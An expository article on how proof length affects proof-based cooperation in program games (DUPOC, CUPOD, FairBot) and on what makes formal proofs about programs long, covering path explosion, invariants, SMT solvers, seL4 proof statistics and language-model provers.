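# Program complexity, the cost of proving what a program does, and designing programs to be easy to reason about

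## Programs that prove things about each other before they act

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program reads the other's source code and then chooses an action. Game theorists use these games to study commitments that the other side can inspect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) have in mind both software and human institutions, such as two companies that read each other's bylaws. Some programs search for a proof, in a fixed system of logic, of what the other program will do, and act on the result. Computer scientists call this formal verification, which means proving that a program has a stated property. Some programs need much longer proofs than others, so the way a designer writes a program can change how other programs treat it.

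The usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the two players play only once. Each player cooperates (C) or defects (D). With the numbers that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, a player receives:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

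Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, 0 instead of −1 if the other defects). Two players who reason this way both defect and get 0 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating, and there is no later round in which to retaliate. When players submit programs that can read each other, a designer who swaps a cooperating program for a defecting one also changes the text that the other program reads, and the other program may respond to the change.

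### Comparing the text

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. He defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs, so no player can gain by changing only their own program. For two players with programs p₁ and p₂, this means that U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) for every program q that player 1 could submit, where U₁ is player 1's payoff, and the same holds for player 2.

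Two copies of DefectBot, the program that defects whatever the opponent, are in program equilibrium, so the old bad outcome survives. Tennenholtz's theorem is that mutual cooperation is also possible, with a program like this one:

```
def ExactCopy(opponent):
    if source code of opponent == my source code:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If both designers submit it, the two texts match, both programs cooperate, and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits anything else, the texts no longer match, the remaining copy defects, and the designer who switched gets at most 0, so neither designer gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz used a more elaborate program of the same type to show that program equilibria can produce any pair of payoffs that some (possibly randomised) pair of actions yields, provided neither player gets less than the other could force on them, which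 is 0 in this Prisoner's Dilemma.

The exact-copy program is older than the theorem. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit it to Howard and to McAfee, and they call it CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its own clique. The trouble is how small the clique is. Suppose that one designer adds a comment, a line for human readers which the computer skips:

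```
def ExactCopy(opponent):
    # cooperate only with copies
    if source code of opponent == my source code:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

This program follows the same rule as the original. But the two texts differ, so each program finds a mismatch and defects, and both designers get 0 instead of 2. Neither designer wanted that or did anything a reasonable person would call defecting. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" because it turns away a program that does the same thing in a different format or language.

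A designer could strip out comments before comparing, but a renamed variable would still cause the same failure. Or the designer could supply a list of acceptable programs. Barasz and colleagues dislike this option because somebody has to decide in advance, outside the program, which opponents belong on the list. They propose that the program work out what the opponent does instead of comparing texts. If both programs did this by running the other's code, each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. (Later authors avoid this by having the programs sometimes act without simulating.) Barasz and colleagues use proof instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, likewise contrasts equality of programs, "a fragile condition",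 with proof-based cooperation, which does not depend on how the opponent's designer implemented it.

That independence has a limit. If two programs behave identically, the same statements about their behaviour are true of both, but those statements may be harder to prove for one program than for the other.

### Proof systems, budgets and soundness

A proof system is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. The programs search for proofs in a system usually called S. Critch, Dennis and Russell take S to be Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, or an extension of it. Arithmetic can describe what programs do because one can code any program as a number (a file on a disk is already a long string of binary digits), and then "program p, run on program q, returns C" becomes a statement about numbers. Duclaux and colleagues specify S completely,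 as Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols for the actions C and D and an axiom under which one of those symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1.

Proof length is the number of symbols needed to write a proof out in S. Informal mathematics skips steps that any reader can fill in, but a proof in S must include every step. Duclaux and colleagues count every symbol of the statement at each step, so a proof is never shorter than the statement it proves.

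The proof budget k is the length of the longest proof a program will search for before it falls back on a default action. FairBot in its original form has no such limit, so if no proof existed, it would search forever and never act. Critch and colleagues describe the crudest search that respects a budget, which goes through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks mechanically whether each one is a valid proof of the statement in question. This is slow because there are so many strings to check. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷ strings of ten characters, and the running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. They acknowledge this and expect practical provers to search far more efficiently.

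The order of the search doesn't affect the outcome of the game, though. As long as the search covers every proof of at most k symbols, it succeeds exactly when S has such a proof. So k limits the length of the proof rather than the time spent searching, and one can often work out what two programs will do without running either of them.

Finally, the proof system S must be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Peano Arithmetic is sound because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules derive only true statements from true ones. If a statement is false, a sound system has no proof of it, so a search will fail however long it runs. But a search limited to proofs of at most k symbols can also fail when the statement is true, because its shortest proof may be longer than that. The program cannot tell these cases apart from the failed search alone, and it takes its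 default action in both.

### Two programs with opposite defaults

Critch and colleagues define two programs around such a search. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a budget:

```
def DUPOC(k)(opponent):
    if S has a proof of at most k symbols that
       opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", is its mirror image:

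```
def CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    if S has a proof of at most k symbols that
       opponent defects against CUPOD(k):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

(Each program refers to itself in the statement it tries to prove. Programmers have a standard technique for this, quining, which lets a program reconstruct its own source code.)

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The exact-copy program has this property, and so, trivially, does DefectBot. DUPOC(k) has it too, and the proof takes three lines:

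1. If DUPOC(k) cooperates, its search has found a proof in S that the opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k).
2. S is sound, so the opponent really does cooperate with DUPOC(k).
3. Hence DUPOC(k) never cooperates while its opponent defects, and its designer never receives −1.

The argument holds whatever the size of k and however complicated the opponent is. A DUPOC with a very small budget is as safe as any other, even against a program that nobody could analyse. The argument does require the axioms of S to be true. If one is false, line 2 fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

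Exchanging C and D in the same three lines shows that CUPOD(k) never exploits its opponent, so its designer never receives 3. This argument does not rule out a payoff of −1 for the designer.

### One fact and two budgets

Critch and colleagues illustrate the role of k by setting CUPOD against DefectBot. CUPOD tries to prove that DefectBot defects against it, which is obviously true to any human who reads DefectBot's single line of code.

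When k = 10, the statement to be proved is `DB(CUPOD(10).source)==D` in the paper's notation. The statement alone is 23 characters long, so no proof of it fits in 10. CUPOD(10) finds no proof and cooperates by default, while DefectBot defects. DefectBot's designer gets 3 and CUPOD's designer gets −1.

Now take k = 10⁹. A proof could first derive from DefectBot's code that it returns D on every input, then apply this to the input CUPOD(10⁹). Critch and colleagues estimate that a hardworking undergraduate could write out the proof by hand with full rigour, and that in any reasonable proof language it would take fewer than a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages. CUPOD(10⁹) therefore finds a proof and defects, and both designers get 0. Written in decimal, the new budget makes the statement to be proved only eight digits longer, but it allows a proof a hundred million times as long.

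The two games differed only in whether the budget was large enough for the proof. DefectBot did the same thing in both, and S had the same axioms.

DUPOC(k) has a corresponding case, in which the opponent is CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. With a tiny budget DUPOC(k) finds no proof of cooperation and defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it cooperates for all sufficiently large k, and their argument shows where the cost lies. S has one general proof that CooperateBot cooperates with DUPOC(k) for every k, of some fixed length N. Applying it to a particular k means writing that number down, which takes a number of symbols proportional to log k. So the search succeeds once

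k ≥ N + c·log k

for some constant c, and since k grows much faster than its logarithm, this eventually holds. The authors establish that a threshold exists and do not compute it, because the theorem they use to obtain the general proof does not reveal its length.

With the two simple opponents and the two searching programs there are four games to consider. Payoffs are in the order of the names.

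| Game | Statement to prove | Very small k | Large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k), CooperateBot | Opponent cooperates (true) | D, C: 3 and −1 | C, C: 2 and 2 |
| DUPOC(k), DefectBot | Opponent cooperates (false) | D, D: 0 and 0 | D, D: 0 and 0 |
| CUPOD(k), CooperateBot | Opponent defects (false) | C, C: 2 and 2 | C, C: 2 and 2 |
| CUPOD(k), DefectBot | Opponent defects (true) | C, D: −1 and 3 | D, D: 0 and 0 |

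The budget matters only where the statement is true. Where it is false, soundness settles the outcome at every k. (Two copies of DUPOC(k) also cooperate once k is large enough, but there the truth of the statement depends on the search itself, and the proof needs a different theorem.)

CooperateBot always cooperates, but if k is small, DUPOC(k) can't prove this within its budget and defects. CooperateBot's designer then gets −1, the same as for cooperating with DefectBot, while DUPOC's designer gets 3 instead of 2. DUPOC(k) responds to cooperation it can't prove within its budget as it does to defection, so an opponent needs legible cooperation, meaning cooperation that the other program can prove within its budget.

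CooperateBot is a single line of code, so a modest budget should be enough to prove what it does. Most programs worth submitting are longer and behave differently in different circumstances. Their designers usually can't set the other side's budget, but they decide what the other side has to prove. They therefore need to know what makes such a proof longer and what to do about it.

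## How branches, loops and length make a proof longer

How much work extra lines of code give a prover depends on whether they run in order, offer a choice or repeat.

### Straight-line code

In straight-line code, every statement runs exactly once, from top to bottom. In *Structured programming*, Edsger Dijkstra counted N steps of reasoning to prove a program of N such statements correct, if the prover already knows what each statement does. A program twice as long therefore takes twice as many steps.

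A common way to prove what a program does is to start from the result it should achieve and work backwards. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, introduced the weakest precondition for this purpose. The weakest precondition of a statement S for a condition Q, written wp(S, Q), is the least that must be true before S runs to guarantee that S finishes without an error and that Q is true afterwards. For example, if S is count := count + 1, which adds one to count, and Q is count ≥ 0, the weakest precondition is count + 1 ≥ 0. Starting from count ≥ 5 would also guarantee the result, but it assumes more than necessary.

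Leino (2004), in *Efficient weakest preconditions*, lists a rule for each kind of statement. The rules for an assignment and for two statements in a row are:

wp(x := E, Q) = Q with E in place of x

wp(S; T, Q) = wp(S, wp(T, Q))

The prover applies the proof rules from the last statement to the first. This produces one formula, called the verification condition. The program is correct if that formula is always true.

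Proof length is measured in symbols rather than steps, though, and literal substitution can waste symbols even in straight-line code. If a program runs x := x + x ten times and the goal is x ≥ 0, the final formula contains 1,024 copies of x. A prover can avoid this by showing that each statement keeps x ≥ 0 true, which takes ten short steps.

### Conditionals copy the goal

Leino treats a conditional as a choice between two routes. One assumes the test b and runs S, and the other assumes that b is false and runs T. This gives the rule

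wp(if b then S else T, Q) = (b ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬b ⇒ wp(T, Q))

In words, if b holds, S must lead to Q, and if b does not hold, T must lead to Q. The goal Q appears once on the left and twice on the right. Since Q stands for everything the rest of the program still has to achieve, the prover has to establish all of that twice. Leino points out that Q is copied even when the rest of the program doesn't depend on which branch ran.

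When a program has two conditionals in a row, the prover works backwards and gets two copies of Q from the later one. The earlier one duplicates both, which makes four. With n two-way tests in sequence, there are 2ⁿ copies, one for each path (a complete route through the program's branches). Researchers call this growth path explosion. Ten tests give 1,024 paths, and thirty give more than a billion.

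### Ten tests and a counter

Here is a program with ten tests, each looking for a feature in the opponent's source code, such as a loop. The tests always finish, and none of them changes the counter.

```
def TenTests(opponent):
    count = 0
    if test1(opponent): count = count + 1
    if test2(opponent): count = count + 1
    ...
    if test10(opponent): count = count + 1
    if count >= 0: return C
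    else:          return D
```

TenTests cooperates with everybody, exactly as CooperateBot does, because the count starts at 0 and never goes down. A prover that applies the rules mechanically takes much longer to get there. Just before the last conditional, the goal is count ≥ 0. Going back past the tenth test turns it into

(test10 ⇒ count + 1 ≥ 0) ∧ (¬test10 ⇒ count ≥ 0)

and going back past all ten produces 1,024 inequalities. They have the form count + j ≥ 0, where j is the number of tests that succeed on the path in question. Since j can only be a number from 0 to 10, nearly all of this is repetition: the inequality count + 5 ≥ 0 alone turns up 252 times.

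The short proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at a given point in the program whichever path the program took to get there. The invariant is "the count is not negative", and the prover shows that it holds between any two tests. It holds at the start because the count is 0. Each test has two cases. If the test succeeds, the count goes up by one and stays non-negative, and if it fails, the count doesn't change. The ten tests therefore give 20 small cases, plus one line for the start and one for the final `return C`. An eleventh test would add two cases to this proof, but would increase a path-by-path proof from 1,024 cases to 2,048.

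Radu Grigore's thesis, *The Design and Algorithms of a Verification Condition Generator* (2012), gives the general form of this method and credits it to Floyd. The prover attaches one condition before each statement and another after it. It then checks that the condition before the first statement is true, that each statement, starting from its "before" condition, establishes its "after" condition, and that each "after" condition implies the "before" condition of any statement that can come next. The number of checks grows with the number of statements and the connections between them, however many paths those connections form, because the conditions don't record which path the program took. For example, eight paths lead to the point after the third test of TenTests, and the same invariant covers all of them.

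In a program game, the prover can also trace a single run, a shortcut that ordinary verification lacks. The proof only has to cover what the opponent does against DUPOC(k), so every test in TenTests has one definite result. This works well if the tests are quick. But if one of them takes a million steps, so does a step-by-step trace of it, and a test that is itself a proof search can be even harder. The invariant proof only requires that each test finishes, whatever its outcome. It also covers every opponent at once, so S can prove the general statement once and apply it to any k, as it does with CooperateBot.

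### Loops

Suppose the ten tests in TenTests are replaced with a loop that reads the opponent's source code character by character and adds 1 to the count for every bracket. Each pass through the loop contains a test, so a source of n characters gives 2ⁿ paths, and a proof about all opponents has to hold for every n. *Symbolic Execution and Debugging Synchronization* (2020) describes the same difficulty in tools that explore a program path by path, where each iteration adds another conditional and a loop that depends on unknown input can create infinitely many branches. Many such tools stop after a fixed number of iterations, so their results cover only the runs that stay within that limit.

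An invariant lets the prover cover every iteration with a few checks. The prover shows that "the count is not negative" is true when the loop begins, that one pass keeps it true whatever the character is, and that it implies the desired result when the loop ends. Because wp also requires the program to finish, the prover needs a quantity that shrinks with each pass, here the number of characters left to read.

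The rules for assignments and conditionals can be applied mechanically, but no rule produces a loop's invariant. In a career retrospective, Donaldson (2026) describes tools such as Dafny, in which the user writes the loop invariants and the tool generates the verification conditions and sends them to an automatic solver. He notes that most interesting questions about programs with unbounded memory are undecidable, so no algorithm can settle all of them. Leino and Logozzo (2005) partly automated the search for invariants by combining a theorem prover with a program that computes stronger ones when the proof needs them. Donaldson reports that large language models have become very good at proposing invariants and proofs, which a separate checker can verify without trusting the model.

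The idealised DUPOC(k) doesn't need anyone to invent an invariant, because it searches every proof within its length limit, including those that use a clever invariant. Only the invariant's length counts towards that limit, not how hard it would be to find. A practical prover cannot search so exhaustively and has to get the invariant some other way.

### When distant lines share a variable

The invariant for TenTests is easy to find because no test depends on the counter. Shared mutable state is a stored value that several parts of a program can read and change. When a program has such state, a prover may have to know what line 3 stored to work out what line 90 does.

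The sharing can be hard to see. Suppose a program sets `a.count` to 5 and then sets `b.count` to 0. If `a` and `b` are two names for the same object, which is called aliasing, `a.count` is now 0. Otherwise it is still 5. The prover has to rule out aliasing or handle both cases, and with ten such names there are 45 pairs to consider. Grigore ran into this problem while writing his own verifier. In Java, he writes, anyone who changes a field of an object must first think about all the code that might use the object under another name. He decided to forbid changes to his program's central data structure, even though he then had to copy parts of it whenever he needed a new version.

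A small change to TenTests makes its tests interact. In the program below, a successful test adds 3 if the count is even and subtracts 3 if it is odd.

```
def Seesaw(opponent):
    count = 0
    if test1(opponent):
        if count is even: count = count + 3
        else:             count = count - 3
    ... (the same for test2 to test10)
    if count >= 0: return C
    else:          return D
```

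Seesaw also cooperates with everybody, since the count is always 0 or 3. But the invariant from TenTests, "the count is not negative", is no longer enough to prove it. That invariant allows a count of 1, which never occurs but which a successful test would take to −2. The proof therefore fails, even though the invariant is true at every point of every run. The proof needs the stronger invariant "the count is 0 or 3". It then has three cases per test (the test fails, succeeds at 0, or succeeds at 3) and 30 in all, which is still short once somebody has noticed the pattern.

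A program may have no pattern that shortens the proof. If each of ten tests adds or subtracts its own amount (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512) and uses the exact count to decide which, as many as 512 different counts can reach the tenth test. If the decisions follow no simple rule, an adequate invariant may have to list the counts one by one, which is hardly better than listing the paths. Complexity theorists doubt that a short proof always exists, even for programs without loops. If some proof system had proofs for all such programs, and the length of the proofs grew only as a fixed power of program size, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which few researchers expect.

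### Shorter formulas and merged paths

Ordinary software often has many tests in sequence, so designers of verification tools have worked hard to reduce the copying of the goal Q. One fix is to give Q a name and write the name twice. Leino shows that this shrinks the formula to roughly the size of the program, or the square of that size if the name has to keep track of the program's variables. He also shows that the smaller formula doesn't help much, because size "is not all that matters". A prover that takes the two halves of the formula in turn looks up the name each time and proves the same thing again.

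Flanagan and Saxe (2001), in *Avoiding Exponential Explosion*, found a way to write Q only once. Their method first gives every new value of a variable its own name, so that count := count + 1 turns into the assumption count₁ = count₀ + 1. After this step no statement changes anything. If Q is true before such a statement it is still true afterwards, and Leino shows that this property justifies the formula

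wp(S, Q) = wp(S, true) ∧ (wlp(S, false) ∨ Q)

The first part means that S cannot go wrong. The second means that either S never reaches its end normally, expressed by wlp(S, false), or Q holds. Flanagan and Saxe report that their formulas grow at worst with the square of the size of the code, and almost in proportion to it in practice. With these formulas, the Extended Static Checker for Java could check large methods that had previously needed too much time and memory. The extra names and the copying between them make the program larger, and Leino notes that code that can raise exceptions may still produce an exponential formula.

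Tools for symbolic execution, which run a program with symbols in place of its inputs, do something similar by merging paths. After the first test of TenTests, such a tool has two states, one with count 0 and one with count 1. It can merge them into one state where the count is "1 if test1 succeeded, otherwise 0". *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) explains that this merger loses no information, but the solver now has to reason about the "if" inside the formula. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) gives an example in which a loop produces a number of states proportional to m, and the merged formula grows at least with the square of m. It proposes looking for regular patterns among the states and merging only those that fit, which was considerably faster in its experiments. A later survey, *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), concludes that merging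 and discarding paths make it feasible to analyze larger programs but don't entirely solve path explosion.

### Why the solver may still face every case

Either technique reduces TenTests to ten short either-or statements (count₁ is count₀ + 1 or count₀, and so on) and one goal, count₁₀ ≥ 0. To prove that the statements imply the goal, verification tools usually use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver searches for a counterexample, and the proof is complete when it has shown that none exists.

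Most of these solvers follow a design called DPLL(T), and *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields* (2026) still describes solving in those terms. One component chooses which alternatives hold, and another checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities can all be true at once. If they can't, the solver records the conflict to avoid repeating it. This often rules out huge numbers of combinations at once, but the method fails on some formulas.

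Henry, Asavoae and colleagues ran into such formulas when they tried to prove how long a program can take (*How to Compute Worst-Case Execution Time by Optimization Modulo Theory*, 2014). Their simplest example is a program of n fragments, each of which does two pieces of work. These take 2 and then 3 units of time if a condition holds, and 3 and then 2 if it doesn't. A human can see that every fragment takes 5 units, so the whole program takes 5n. The solver looks for a run that takes longer than 5n. It can't rule one out after considering only some of the fragments, because it hasn't yet excluded the possibility that the rest bring the total above 5n. So it has to rule out all 2ⁿ combinations separately. Every state-of-the-art solver they tried took exponential time.

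David Monniaux, who worked on that study, explains in *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) that better search heuristics cannot help, because a pure DPLL(T) solver can combine only the basic statements that already occur in the formula. "This fragment takes at most 5 units" is not among them. TenTests has the same structure, since its formula doesn't contain "count₃ is not negative". A computer can quickly check the 1,024 cases that ten tests produce, but 42 tests would produce more than four trillion.

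Henry and colleagues added the missing statements themselves by computing a simple upper bound on the running time of each portion of the program and appending it to the formula. These bounds follow from the rest of the formula, so they don't change the answer. The solver had hit the time limit on all the largest test programs, but with the bounds it finished some of them in less than a minute. The bounds made the formula longer but the proof much shorter. A more compact formula doesn't necessarily avoid a long proof. Hadarean, Horn and King (2015), in *A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs*, compared two ways of writing the same problem as a formula, one far more compact than the other for large instances, and proved the same exponential lower bound on proof length for both.

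The proof system S doesn't have this restriction. A proof in S may introduce any intermediate statement that S can express, so the 20-case proof of TenTests is available to DUPOC(k) even though a pure DPLL(T) solver could never produce it. A designer who wants to know whether a real prover will prove that a program cooperates therefore has to consider which intermediate statements that prover can generate. The wording may matter too. Donaldson notes that renaming variables or reordering assertions can make a solver fail on something it proved before, much as an added comment made two copies of ExactCopy defect.

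### Proving a procedure once

All ten tests in TenTests do the same thing with their result, so the designer could move that step into a procedure, `tally`, which takes the count and a test's result and returns the new count. *Realization and Extension of Abstract Operation Contracts for Program Logic* (Pelevina, 2014) describes two ways the Java verifier KeY can handle a call to such a procedure. It can insert the procedure's code at the call, which brings back all the paths. Or it can use a contract, which consists of a precondition the caller must meet and a postcondition the procedure guarantees in return.

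The precondition of `tally` is that the count it receives is not negative, and the postcondition is that the count it returns is not negative. The prover checks the code of `tally` against this contract once, which takes two cases. At each of the ten calls, it checks only the precondition and can then rely on the postcondition. In general, if a program calls a procedure with p paths m times in a row, inserting the procedure's code at each call gives the verifier pᵐ paths, while using a contract gives the prover p cases and m short checks.

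Somebody has to write the contract, and it has to state everything that callers need, because the caller's proof no longer uses the procedure's code. The contract for `tally` would be useless for Seesaw, where a non-negative count can lead to a negative one; the designer of Seesaw would have to write "0 or 3" into both halves. Changing a procedure's contract also breaks every proof that relied on the old one, as Pelevina points out. She extended KeY to carry out most of a proof with placeholders for the contract's conditions and fill in the actual conditions at the end, so that much of the work can be reused after a change.

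### Branches that interact

Contracts, invariants and the added time bounds all work by cutting a program into parts and passing a short statement from one part to the next. They fail, or take much more work, when no short statement is enough. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from graph theory, a lemma about removing a point from a network without changing the largest number of connections that any point has. The proof has to coordinate several definitions that depend on each other, and the human version takes more than 25 commands. An automatic prover failed on the whole lemma, and so did eight attempts by the language model GPT-5.2, although all eight had the right overall plan. The paper's system, Quarry, proved the lemma by splitting it into 12 subgoals, the smallest of which involved only one or two definitions each. This approach does not always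 succeed. On three collections of theorems, Quarry proved 55, 52 and 16 per cent within ten minutes per theorem.

Branches therefore lengthen a proof most when they interact. The prover can handle ten independent tests separately and add up the cases. But if each test depends on exactly what the earlier ones did, the cases may multiply, and one more test can double the length of the proof while adding a single line to the program.

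## How well program size predicts the cost of a proof

A program's line count might be a fair guide to the length of its proof on average, though it can't determine that length exactly. The best evidence comes from engineers who have proved that real software works and counted the lines.

Their counts don't measure proof length in S directly. A verification engineer writes a proof script, which is a list of instructions for a proof assistant, a program that fills in routine steps and checks the result. One line of script may stand for a few symbols in a fully written-out proof, or for thousands. The script is also only the proof that somebody found, while DUPOC(k) cooperates if any proof fits within k. The figures can show how proof effort grows with program size, but they don't give a value for k.

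### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and passes messages between programs. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the C code does what its specification (a formal description of the intended behaviour) requires. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page kept by the group behind the proof, gives the size of the kernel as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C. The whole proof script has 200,000 lines, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. According to Donaldson, about 165,000 of these make up the central argument, and the rest are frameworks, libraries and generated proofs.

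That is about 19 lines of proof for each line of C. He also gives figures for CompCert, a verified C compiler, which has around 6,000 lines of compiler and 32,000 lines of correctness proof, or a little over five lines of proof for each line of compiler. The first program needed five times as much proof as CompCert, although the two are of broadly similar length.

*QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that the first seL4 proofs took around 20 person-years. The operating-systems researcher Gernot Heiser attributes 11 of those person-years to the kernel itself and most of the rest to libraries that later projects could reuse (*Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, microkerneldude, 2025).

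The seL4 team then tried to find out what had determined how much work the proof took. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) summarises three studies. In the first, the team isolated the code and specification for each service that the kernel offers to other programs, and compared their lengths. The correlation between the length of the C code and the length of the more detailed of two specifications was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. A standard industry measure of how much functionality a program offers, which the team worked out from the user manual, hardly correlated with code length (0.19). Because services with longer code also tend to have longer specifications, it is hard to separate the effects of the two on proof effort using seL4 alone.

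In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues compared proof size with effort, using the development history of nine projects. Effort grew linearly with size, and twice as many lines of proof took about twice as many weeks. Klein and colleagues give an R² (the share of the variation in effort that the fitted line accounts for) of 0.914 for whole projects and 0.93 for 24 individual contributions. The number of weeks per line differed considerably between these two analyses.

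### Proof size against statement size

The third study, *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015), looked at what makes a proof long. It covered 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results) from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other verification projects. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) describes the measurements in detail.

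The size of a statement is the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions that those definitions use, and so on down. The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove the lemma, including every earlier lemma in the same project that it relies on. In each project the researchers fitted a curve of the form

proof size = a·x² + b·x + c

where x is the size of the statement.

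Some statements mentioned large definitions that were irrelevant to the proof. For example, one can prove "either C or not C" without knowing what C means, even if C takes 300 definitions to explain. The researchers therefore also calculated an idealised size, which leaves out any definition that the proof doesn't use.

| Project | Lemmas | Idealised size of main statement | Lines of proof for main statement | R² with full size | R² with idealised size |
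|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 949 | 32,214 | 0.845 | 0.937 |
| seL4 refinement | 4,143 | 1,746 | 67,856 | 0.724 | 0.799 |
| seL4 access control | 724 | 1,083 | 8,116 | 0.735 | 0.889 |
| seL4 information flow | 1,665 | 1,323 | 19,579 | 0.154 | 0.730 |
| JinjaThreads (a Java-like language) | 5,215 | 453 | 39,821 | 0.457 | 0.694 |
| SAT solver | 481 | 57 | 21,788 | 0.798 | 0.802 |

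On the fitted curve for the seL4 invariants, a statement with an idealised size of 400 needs about 5,300 lines of proof, and one of 800 needs about 24,300, so doubling the statement's size makes the proof more than four times as long.

Matichuk gives an informal reason for the square. Suppose a verifier wants to prove n properties of a program with k lines. Any line might break any property, so there are n × k things to check. Ten properties and 100 lines make 1,000 checks, and doubling both makes 4,000. In a kernel, the number of properties grows with the code because each new feature adds data structures with their own invariants, which all the other features have to preserve.

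DUPOC(k) only has to prove that its opponent cooperates. If one invariant is enough to prove this, as in TenTests, the number of checks grows in proportion to the opponent's size. Growth like seL4's should appear only if each new part of the opponent needs its own invariant and can also break the other parts' invariants.

The fits are less useful for prediction than they look. Idealised size gives the best results, but nobody can calculate it until the proof is finished. Full size is available earlier, but in the information-flow project it explained only 15 per cent of the variation. The lemmas are also not independent observations, because the lines of one lemma count again in the proof of every lemma that uses it.

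The curves also differ greatly between projects. The SAT solver's main statement has an idealised size of 57 and took 21,788 lines to prove, while the access control statement has a size of 1,083 and took 8,116 lines. An engineer who applied one project's curve to another could be wrong by a factor of hundreds. Klein and colleagues also report a later analysis of the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of proofs. The quadratic curve fitted well (R² above 0.7) for only about 50 of some 200 entries, and most of the best-fitting entries were about software.

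Changes to a program can also require a lot of proof work. The seL4 team added reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message from another program, and according to Donaldson re-verifying the kernel took around a person-year. That is about 5 per cent of the original 20 person-years for one feature. The team had to prove that the new code preserved the existing invariants and update the existing proofs to account for it.

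### Machine provers

People wrote those scripts, and some of the effort may come from the limits of human patience. Language models offer a separate test. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge and colleagues, 2024) tests whether they can restore deleted hints, such as loop invariants, that the verifier Dafny needs to check a program. It uses more than 750 programs with about 53,000 lines of code in total. The best model succeeded on 68 per cent of the programs, and success rates fell as programs got longer and needed more hints.

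That result describes the models of 2024. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, reported that success on the same kind of task had risen to 96 per cent within about a year. With so few failures left, researchers need harder tasks to tell whether models still fail more often on long programs.

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a set of harder tasks. An AI agent wrote Rust solutions to programming exercises, and a translation tool turned the solutions into definitions for the proof assistant Lean. A second agent wrote statements about the programs. A prover based on an unmodified commercial language model then had 30 minutes to work on each statement. It could split the work among many copies of itself, and the hardest proofs used more than 300 copies.

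This prover had already settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a 2025 benchmark on which the best score originally reported was 4.9 per cent. On the new tasks it proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements, including 66.7 per cent of those about exercises labelled easy and 37.6 per cent of those about hard ones. The type of statement made a bigger difference, with rates of 84.1 per cent for statements about edge cases and 31.0 per cent for explicit contracts. These comparisons don't isolate length, since a hard exercise may need a longer solution, a subtler one or both.

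The median file that Lean accepted had 104 lines, including the invariants, supporting lemmas and comments, and the longest had 1,167. The typical proof is probably longer than the median, which excludes the 943 statements that the prover left unresolved. Some of these may have long proofs and others may be false. The researchers can't tell which, and a failed search by DUPOC(k) leaves the same uncertainty.

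They describe seven programs in detail:

| Program | Lines of Rust | Lines in accepted file | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct values on diagonals | 55 | 1,167 | Shifting the input leaves the result unchanged |
| Triangular sum | 22 | 431 | Reversing the input leaves the result unchanged |
| Subset XOR | 19 | 412 | The result is exactly right |
| Matrix reshape | 50 | 366 | The result is exactly right |
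| Even/odd sort | 67 | 336 | The program finishes without error and its output has the right length |
| Relative sort | 59 | 289 | The program finishes without error |
| Bottom-up merge sort | 66 | No proof found | The program finishes without error |

The 55-line program needed more than three times as much proof as the 67-line one, and the shortest program needed more than either of the two sorting programs that the prover verified. Seven hand-picked examples can't establish a trend, but they show that predictions from line count can be far off.

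The 55-line and 67-line programs both have six loops, so the number of loops doesn't explain the gap. The 67-line program sorts the values in even and odd positions separately. The statement proved about it doesn't require the output to be in order, so the proof only has to track the lengths of the lists. For instance, after the program has read i values, one list has (i + 1)/2 entries and the other has i/2, both rounded down. The statement about the 55-line program compares two runs on different inputs, and its proof has to relate the two runs through all six loops.

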